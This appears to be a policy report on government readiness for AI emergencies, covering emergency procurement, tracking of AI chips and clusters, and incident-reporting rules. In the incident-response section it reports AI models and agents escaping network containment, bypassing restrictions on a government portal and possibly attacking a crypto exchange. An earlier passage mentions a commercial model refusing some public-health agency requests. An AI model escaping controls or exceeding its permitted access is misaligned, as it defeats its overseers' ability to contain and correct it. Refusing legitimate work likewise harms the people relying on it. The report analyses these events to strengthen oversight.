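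All four suppliers are frontier developers, so an AI crisis could create a conflict of interest that ordinary defence purchasing does not. If the copied model on the rented servers came from one of them, officials might have to investigate it with tools from the same company, whose staff would have reasons to play down the problem. Officials would then need a second supplier for an independent investigation, even if the first one's product worked perfectly.

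Safety controls can also make a purchased model useless at a bad moment, as they did for Hugging Face's security team. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing suggests that either side acted in bad faith. But a public-health agency would rather discover such refusals before an outbreak.

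### Britain's priority lane

Britain's purchases during COVID-19 are a better guide to buying in an emergency, because officials had to sign thousands of contracts during the crisis. The government had awarded over 8,600 by 31 July 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Four out of five were for personal protective equipment (PPE) such as masks and gowns.

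Officials received too many offers of PPE to examine them all at once, so they set up a high-priority lane for suppliers recommended by ministers' offices, members of Parliament, officials and senior health staff, whose leads they considered more credible or more urgent. NAO's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that 47 of the 493 suppliers in this lane won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane, a success rate almost fourteen times as high. This does not prove favouritism, since the recommended companies may have been better on average, but it is difficult to check because officials did not always record who had recommended a supplier. They also put at least one company, PestFix, in the lane by mistake.

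Checks on suppliers came late too. The health department awarded 71 companies contracts worth £1.5 billion before it standardised its eight-stage approval process, according to HFMA's *Early Covid procurement lacked transparency, says NAO*. Most of those contracts delivered, and the department cancelled only three.

Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, took the government to court. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had broken its duty to treat suppliers equally by using the priority lane. The court granted no further remedy, because the suppliers in the case would very probably have won their contracts anyway.

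The government gained less from this speed than the number of contracts suggests. NAO's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that most of the orders did not arrive in time for the first wave, when many front-line workers reported shortages. The rise in prices alone cost taxpayers around £10 billion. Prices rose mainly because of a worldwide scramble for supplies, and a perfectly fair process would have faced the same market. A country that had arranged supplies before the pandemic could have avoided much of this cost.

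An AI emergency could create its own priority lane, because officials who need evaluators or secure computing within days will call the companies they know, which may not be the best ones. Waiting for a full competition would be worse. Governments can avoid both problems by holding the competition early, vetting several companies and agreeing prices and terms, so that in a crisis an official only has to place an order. This is particularly important for classified work, because Anthropic's clearance took 18 months.

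### What to count

Procurement lead time, as now measured, is a poor substitute for the median number of days to contract in an emergency, which is the obvious measure to start with. Most of the purchases behind the Pentagon's median are unrelated to emergencies, and signing a contract does not put anything into use. A better measure would run from when an official states the need to when the supplier's people or software begin work. Real AI emergencies are rare, so a government would have to collect most of its data by placing small, unannounced test orders. It should publish the slowest result along with the median, because if four orders take a day and the fifth takes three months, the median is still one day.

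Another useful measure is the share of critical uses with a tested second supplier. An agency would list the tasks it cannot stop doing and count those that another company's product has already performed on the actual network, with the necessary clearances. If it has 20 such tasks and has tested an alternative for five, it scores 25 percent. Having four companies under contract does not by itself raise the score. Two suppliers that depend on the same cloud provider should count as one in any crisis that could take down that provider. Someone outside the agency should review the list, because an agency could inflate its score by leaving off difficult tasks.

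The number of days needed to switch is harder to fake but takes more work to measure. The Pentagon's 180 days was a deadline, so it doesn't show how long a replacement would have taken. An agency could measure this by moving one live task to its second supplier each year and recording how long the new system took to match the old one on the agency's own tests. Part of the delay would probably come from approval. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before allowing it into operational use, and a competitor's model would presumably need similar checks. A department that could sign an emergency contract in two days but needed five months to approve and install the product would gain almost nothing by signing faster.

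## Compute visibility: what the US government can see of AI computing power

Even if officials can sign a contract with outside experts in an hour, the experts can't help until officials know where to send them. In the hypothetical crisis, officials would have to locate the rented chips and find out who rented them under a false name. US rules on what the government can learn about AI computing power have changed repeatedly since 2023. By the end of 2026, the government had a stronger legal claim to information about some data centres in Malaysia than about those in Virginia.

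### Why computing power is easier to see than software

AI chips are easier to track than trained models. A model is a file that can be copied without leaving a mark on the original, while a chip has to be made, shipped, installed, powered and cooled. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A government that could see these companies' order records would know roughly how many chips exist, though not where they all ended up.

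Large numbers of chips also need a lot of electricity. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes use. The local power company has to know about a customer of that size, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has used electricity as a warning sign. Its May 2025 guidance called for extra checks on data centres that could supply 10 megawatts or more to advanced chips (summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*). At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 6,700 chips.

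None of this shows what the chips are doing. A data center used to train a new model looks much the same from above as one used to answer chatbot users' questions. To tell them apart, officials need information from the owner or the customer.

### How many operations a training run takes

American rules have mostly sorted training runs by size. Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

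operations = chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach, since they lose time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, at 35 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is about 4.1 × 10^26 operations, four times the 10^26 at which the American reporting duty of 2023 applied. That duty also covered any computing cluster with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second. Fairly ordinary changes to the inputs bring a run below one or both limits:

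| Chips | Utilisation | Days | Operations in the run | Top speed of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35% | 90 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| 100,000 | 35% | 22 | 9.98 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| 50,000 | 30% | 50 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^19 |
| 24,000 | 35% | 90 | 9.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^19 |

Officials would still have heard about the chips used in the 22-day run, because the cluster itself was large enough to report, but not about the runs on 50,000 and 24,000 chips.

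An outsider has to guess most of these inputs. For a 90-day run on 30,000 such chips, assuming 25 percent utilisation gives 8.7 × 10^25 operations, and assuming 50 percent gives 1.7 × 10^26. Even an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the dates could therefore not tell whether the company had to report.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden created the reporting duty in his executive order of 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act. Companies developing or planning to develop large models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and total computing power. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

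BIS sent out a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, but only to companies it had already identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system that would have required companies to report without being asked. Under the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify it.

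Under such a system, officials would have learned of most big projects months ahead, because assembling 100,000 chips takes long planning. The system would have been little help in an emergency, however. A company that decided on 16 April to start a 90-day training run that same day would have finished on 14 July, one day before its next notification was due.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and BIS appears never to have finalized it. Since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, developers in the United States seem to have had no general federal duty to report large training runs or clusters. Officials can still ask for this information, and companies that have voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre may well provide it. BIS presumably still has the answers to the 2024 survey, but the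 industry has changed greatly since then.

### From reporting to export licences

The Trump administration put more effort into tracking chips abroad, through export controls. A company that needs a licence has to tell BIS what it is selling and to whom, so officials learn more when more sales need one. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A later draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In January 2026, BIS had stopped presuming refusal for certain chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200, and begun reviewing applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises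 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists customer checks and safeguards against remote access among the conditions.

Remote access had long been a gap in these controls, because a Chinese company can use a chip without owning it, for example by renting time on a machine in Malaysia over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way fell outside export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

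The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A company counts as based there if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are there. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

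The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. If the chips in the example above reach their speed with 16-bit numbers, each scores 1,500 × 16 = 24,000, so 500 of them reach the threshold. The 2024 proposal would not have covered clusters of fewer than about 67,000 such chips.

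BIS will learn most from licence applications, which will mainly cover customers whom a seller or operator has already recognised as Chinese. A customer who rents through a shell company will not appear in any application unless the operator's checks uncover the real owner. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt in those countries if the exporter reports the sale. BIS will therefore receive reports on American companies' chips in Malaysia, but no equivalent duty covers their chips in Virginia.

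Chips that have already been diverted are harder to find. In May 2026 BIS allowed data centres, until further notice, to keep using controlled chips that had reached them without a valid licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). This spared operators who had bought in good faith, but it gave operators little reason to report the chips.

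The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What Nvidia knew about its chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that the company had long denied that its most advanced chips were being diverted to China. Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell these to data centres and cloud companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).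 Officials who ask Nvidia where a chip is may therefore learn only who bought it first.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Reports of the hearing differ on when Huang learned of the problem. NPR reported that he heard of a government investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times reported that he learned of possible diversion in 2025, which may be a separate event. Huang said Nvidia was learning about other firms that Megaspeed may have worked with "through media reports, just as you are".

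Two days earlier, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary, as reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Some of these answers may reflect legal caution, and the questions were not only about chips. Still, a government would be unwise to depend on a supplier's memory to know where chips are.

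It is also unclear how much the government knew. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it had told Nvidia. If the letters contain specific warnings, some officials knew about the problem well before the rest of the government acted. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

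### What Brussels and outside researchers can see

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower than the American one. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would cross it in a little over two days, and every run in the table exceeds it. The EU also adds up the compute from different stages of training. The American proposal applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations and did not specify whether companies had to do the same.

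The duty has applied since August 2025, including to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. An American developer may therefore have to tell the European Commission about a model that it need not report to the US government. But the Commission learns only about models, not about computing clusters or who rents them, and the duty may not cover a model that is never offered in Europe.

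Researchers have learned a lot about AI computing power without any legal powers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the compute behind published models from their size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. By mid-2025 it had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. It also tracks data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts for the computers alone. In 2024 BIS cited Epoch AI's list of large models when it argued that hardly any model in use exceeded 10^26.

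Satellite images and public records work best for finding the largest sites and those that companies announce. The 500 chips that matter under the November rule fit into 63 servers, which could stand in one room of an ordinary building. Satellites cannot identify such a room, and public records rarely name the customers who rent the machines.

### Objections to counting operations

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds for the American reporting duty. One problem is that fixed thresholds go out of date, covering more companies as computing gets cheaper. In September 2024 BIS expected zero to 15 companies to meet its thresholds. Five months later, xAI released Grok 3, whose training Epoch AI estimated at several times 10^26 operations. Fixed thresholds can also miss important models, because better methods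 let developers achieve more with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier, generally weaker GPT-4.5.

Compute is thus a poor measure of danger, but it can still be an easy way to decide which companies to question, because a company can estimate the size of a training run before there is a model to test. The threshold needs regular revision, which BIS had promised.

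The more serious objection is that running a model can be as dangerous as training one. In the hypothetical crisis, 5,000 of the chips described above could perform at most 7.5 × 10^18 operations per second, less than a tenth of the cluster threshold. At 35 percent utilisation, they would take about 440 days to perform 10^26 operations. A stolen model could do great harm long before then, and the 2023 duty would never have applied to the customer.

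Lowering the cluster threshold to 5,000 chips would help, but it would cover many more owners. It might be better to have cloud companies verify their customers' identities and keep records that officials can request. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office. The requirement would have had to apply to domestic customers too to cover this case, because a person who rents under a false name can also give a false country.

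Companies also complain that reporting is a burden. BIS estimated the paperwork for its quarterly reports at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work, which is trivial for companies that spend billions on chips.

Their worry about secrets is more convincing. A government file listing every large cluster, every planned training run and the defences around the weights would be valuable to foreign spies. The law requires BIS to keep the reports confidential, but that would not prevent theft, and BIS itself asked the public how it should store them. One answer is to collect less. For an emergency, officials mainly need each cluster's location, owner and size, and a phone number that someone answers at night. Companies could keep their security details on their own premises, where cleared officials could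 read them.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could reveal smuggling without relying on the buyer's word. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require them for exported advanced chips. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

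If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away, because light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A late reply proves much less, because a slow network can also delay the reply from a nearby chip.

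The method fails if a smuggler can extract the key and use it to respond from another machine. A chip still in its box, like those in the servers at Megaspeed, doesn't respond. Even with perfect location checks on every chip, a company could rent the machines to a customer it has never identified. Location checks would therefore complement, not replace, the November rule, which concerns who uses the chips.

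Nvidia has argued against building "kill switches" into chips because hackers could use them too. A location check does not need a kill switch, because it only has to report that a chip is missing. Officials can then decide what to do.

### Testing what officials know

The most basic measure is the share of large clusters that officials know about. A cluster should count as known only if officials have its location, owner, approximate size and a working contact. Nobody has a complete list of clusters, but officials can estimate the share by comparing their list with one compiled independently. Suppose officials know of 80 clusters and outside researchers have found 50, of which 40 are on both lists. Officials know 80 percent of the researchers' clusters, which suggests that their own 80 are about 80 percent of a true total of 100. The estimated share will be too high if both lists contain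 mostly famous sites, so the government should calculate it separately for larger and smaller clusters.

To test their chip counts, officials could record an estimate for a randomly chosen site before sending inspectors to count. If they expect 40,000 chips and find 50,000, the error is 20 percent of the actual count. They should average the absolute errors across sites so that an overestimate at one doesn't hide an underestimate at another. If an owner refuses to open the boxes, officials should count the site as a failure and keep it in the results. They could also compare the number of chips shipped to a country with the number they can locate there. Some of the missing chips will be broken or in storage, but an unusually large gap would be a good reason to investigate.

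The number of hours officials need to identify a cluster's user matters most in a crisis. The 2024 proposal gave companies 30 days (720 hours) to answer questions. To test the response time, an examiner could pick a cluster on a Friday evening and ask the duty officer who controls the work on it. With the cloud company's consent, the examiner could have rented some of the chips beforehand through a shell company. Timing should stop only when officials name the person behind the shell company, because the first name they get in the hypothetical crisis is false.

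The test should allow only the powers that officials already have, with a separate request for each customer. A government could cut the time to minutes by giving itself permanent access to every cloud company's customer records, but that would put thousands of ordinary businesses under surveillance. Some of the clusters in the test should belong to small companies that have never dealt with the government.

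## Incident response: two cases from autumn 2026

Once officials know who controls a cluster, someone still has to stop whatever is running on it and repair the damage. This response chain has six steps. Someone detects a problem and notifies those who need to know, including the government. Specialists assess what has happened and how much worse it could get. A person with authority decides what to do. Engineers contain the problem, for instance by disconnecting machines from the internet. The organisation then recovers by restoring its services and fixing the flaw behind the incident.

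The order of the steps can change. An organisation under attack may disconnect its systems before investigating, because a full assessment gives the attacker more time. In autumn 2026 an American company and a British ministry each had to work through the chain, and they had trouble at different steps.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On Sunday 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an unreleased research model on an information-search task. The model was not supposed to have live internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The incident was minor compared with the July break-in at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that it harmed anyone. It was still alarming because OpenAI had tightened its controls after July and the model got past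 them.

Detection worked well, but the automatic shutdown failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That was about five times the limit OpenAI had set in August, when it adopted a rule that a flagged process must stop unless someone clears it within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

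A rule of this kind puts containment before assessment, which is a sensible default for a training run because an unnecessary halt wastes the company's time and money but hurts nobody else. But the rule depends on a working shutdown mechanism, and OpenAI discovered during an incident that its own had failed.

The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own controls. It also decided to start a new training run for the model involved instead of resuming the old one. Work on the other models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes frontier training without any live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's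 output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time someone takes to give the order.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. No authority appears to have ordered the pause, and officials would have struggled to check it. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about the possible attack.

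### When the authorities learned of it

OpenAI published its report on Friday 25 September, five days after the incident. It may have told officials privately before then, but there appears to be no public record that it did.

It probably had no legal duty to tell them. California's Senate Bill 53, the main American law on such reports, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially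 higher catastrophic risk.

The September incident comes closest to the fourth, since the model got around a control. But exploiting a gap in a filter is not obviously deception, and asking a chatbot a research question is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. California had already interpreted the law narrowly. Mission Local reports that the state decided even the July break-in, which TechSpot says compromised accounts on four services, fell below the reporting threshold.

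If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery, until 5 October, to report. It could therefore have stopped its most important work, rebuilt its controls and resumed the work before the report was due.

Other governments waited much longer for news. In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records, but the authorities heard about the incident only in September and until then did not know there was anything to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another late disclosure. OpenAI's explanation is that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. That is true of the many odd things models do in training that affect nobody outside,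 but it is a poor excuse for the Australian case, because a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a government that its software has bypassed controls on a government website.

OpenAI has since asked California for stricter rules. In August it called for mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing and for stronger cybersecurity, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert suggests that such rules could also hold back competitors less able to absorb the cost. OpenAI may want the rules both for safety and for this advantage. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

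### The attack on Britain's benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pensions and most of its benefits. It detected suspicious activity on the evening of Wednesday 25 November and took many of its public online services offline the next day, according to Faisal's *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, dates the shutdown to Friday. Nobody has said publicly when the attackers first got in, so it is unclear how long the department took to notice them.

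People could no longer make or update claims online for universal credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, or for personal independence payment, which helps with the costs of disability. The outage also disrupted Tell Us Once, a service that lets bereaved families report a death to several public bodies at once. The department said that regular payments continued, but some claimants reported missed or late ones, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The department moved 600 extra staff to its telephone lines. Universal credit was back online by 2 December, after six days, but online pension and disability services were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

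As far as anyone outside the investigation knows, the containment harmed the public more than the attack did. Disconnecting the systems was still reasonable, since some of them held personal data and the government has so far found no evidence that the attackers took any. But halting by default does far more harm here than in a training run. Someone who had just lost a job needed to claim that week, and the first universal credit payment normally takes about five weeks. The 600 telephone staff were as much a part of the response as the engineers, because a department can responsibly disconnect its systems quickly only if it has another way to serve people.

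The government has been less clear about the role of AI. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". Later in the same answer he said the government was confirming it. Downing Street kept to the weaker wording that day, as Martin reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers ran fast automated scripts long before they had language models. Burnham may have had better evidence that he could not discuss.

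He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, is investigating along with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) lists what remained unknown on 1 December: how the attackers got in, who they were, whether AI helped human hackers or ran the intrusion itself, and which agency had concluded that AI was involved.

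These questions hardly mattered in the first hours, since the department would have disconnected its systems either way, but they matter a great deal for the next steps. If the attackers ran an agent on a commercial model, the model's provider may hold records that could identify them, and an official has to ask for those records before the provider deletes them. If the attackers only used a chatbot to write their scripts faster, most of the remedy is ordinary security work. Shortly before the attack, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said that they exploited known weaknesses.

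### Reporting rules and their deadlines

Several governments have written deadlines for telling the authorities about incidents, though some of those deadlines do not yet apply.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
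| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, since August 2025 |
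| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Operators of essential services, data centres, larger IT suppliers | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report | The sector's regulator and the NCSC | Needs further regulations |

The EU code sets specific deadlines where the Act's wording is vague. Signatories, which include OpenAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. They have ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these parts of the Act since August 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest, but they kept the original date for the duties on general-purpose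 models.

The New York deadline is much shorter than California's, but it was not in force for either case. The British bill would not have covered the DWP even if it had been in force, because it leaves out central government departments. Data protection law does require the DWP to tell the regulator within 72 hours about a personal data breach that puts people at risk. Whether this attack was such a breach is hard to judge from outside.

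All these reporting deadlines run from when somebody in the organisation becomes aware of an incident, which favours companies with poor monitoring. OpenAI seems to have needed about a week to connect the July break-in to its own tests, so a 72-hour deadline would have let it wait until about ten days after the break-in to tell the authorities.

The AI laws would also have been of little use to the DWP. They place the duty to report on the developer, which may not know that an attacker is using its model, and the damage to Britain's benefits system was probably well below California's threshold of $1 billion. Even if the developer had noticed, there might have been no law requiring it to tell the British government.

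Internal use is another weak point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, applies its risk process to released models but only "in some cases" to models used internally. SB 53 does require large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use. Such a summary could have prepared officials for an incident like September's, but it would not have told them that one had happened.

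### After the report arrives

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which deals mostly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its staff are used to emergencies at night and already know the police and fire services, but presumably few of them can judge a frontier model. The office must also report to the legislature and the governor. According to the text published by CounselStack, it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The law gives the office no power to enter a company, examine a model or require a repair. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, but those punish a company for breaking the law and do not stop a model.

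Two proposals from 2025 address this gap. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It mainly advises governments and developers to agree in advance on the warning signs, who alerts whom, and how to contain a system. By these categories, OpenAI did well at detection in September and badly at containment, and it may not have escalated the incident outside the company until the public report.

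Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a law with three phases. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", an argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. After an incident, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would then help change the developer's security and containment procedures. Ortega borrows these requirements from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where government involvement after an accident is routine.

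The third phase is the most valuable part because it gives the agency a way to act on the report. After 20 September, OpenAI alone decided when its repair was good enough to resume training. It may have judged correctly, but it was losing money every day, and its previous round of repairs had just failed. An outside engineer with a say in the restart would have been a useful check. But Ortega's regime begins at deployment, and the September model was still in training. The regime would have to include internal models to cover the incidents that have actually occurred. If it had, a 24-hour notice would have reached officials on Monday 21 September, four days before the public learned anything.

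Some incidents will also cross borders. If an American model that nobody controlled began attacking Chinese servers, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American operation, and Washington would need to explain quickly that it was not. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel may not help if one side refuses to use it. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US Defense Secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call even though the two countries had a secure line.

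### Does reporting exist without response?

The two cases support only part of the conclusion one might draw from the California law, that governments have built a way to report AI incidents but no way to respond to them.

Reporting rules mostly cover harm that has already become severe. California's law did not require OpenAI to tell an authority about the September incident, and probably no other law did either. Warnings are most useful while an incident has done little damage and officials still have time to act, but the thresholds exempt companies from reporting at that stage. Lower thresholds would bring in many more reports, most of them trivial. A short form due within 24 hours for any unauthorised access to an outside system would probably be a fair compromise, since the company has to investigate such an event anyway.

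In both cases, the owner of the affected systems responded to the incident. Britain disconnected its own systems within about a day, reassigned hundreds of staff and put experienced investigators to work. OpenAI contained its own model in under three hours and then paused for 11 days. Neither case shows a government responding to an incident inside a company. The reason is partly legal, because the power to order a shutdown is separate from the duty to report. It is also partly practical, because an official who learns of an incident five days late, from a public report, is too late to contain it.

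### Hours, owners and telephone calls

The obvious measure of incident response is how many hours each step takes. The clock should start when the incident begins, not when someone discovers it, and investigators can often reconstruct the start time from computer records. Public accounts of the OpenAI incident give good figures for detection (15 minutes) and containment (under three hours), but none for notifying the government. For the DWP, the detection time is missing. A government should record missing times as missing and count them, because otherwise a report that included only the flattering times would look excellent.

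Adding the times for each step into one total would be a mistake, because a good total could hide a long wait at the step that mattered. The steps can also overlap, as they did when the DWP contained the attack long before it finished assessing it. Recovery needs two figures, one for the first essential service to return and one for the last. The DWP restored universal credit, the first, in six days, but had not restored the last by 2 December. As with emergency contracts, most of the data would have to come from rehearsals.

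A second measure is the number of steps with a named owner, meaning a particular person, with a deputy, who can act without asking anyone else. In the United States the owner of most steps is unclear, since CNAS and CSET favoured different lead agencies and the President has since created a task force above both agencies. In Britain the NCSC is an obvious owner for assessing a cyberattack, yet nobody has said publicly which agency concluded that AI was involved in the attack on the DWP. An examiner could ask each agency separately who owns each step and award a point only when they all give the same name. Separate interviews are harder to fake than an organisation chart.

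An examiner could also phone the government's contact for AI incidents at random times, including at night and on public holidays, to test whether anyone answers. The examiner would pose as a small server company that has never dealt with officials. A call should count as a success only if a person answers within, say, ten minutes and can reach a decision-maker. A recorded message or a promise to call back the next working day would be a failure.

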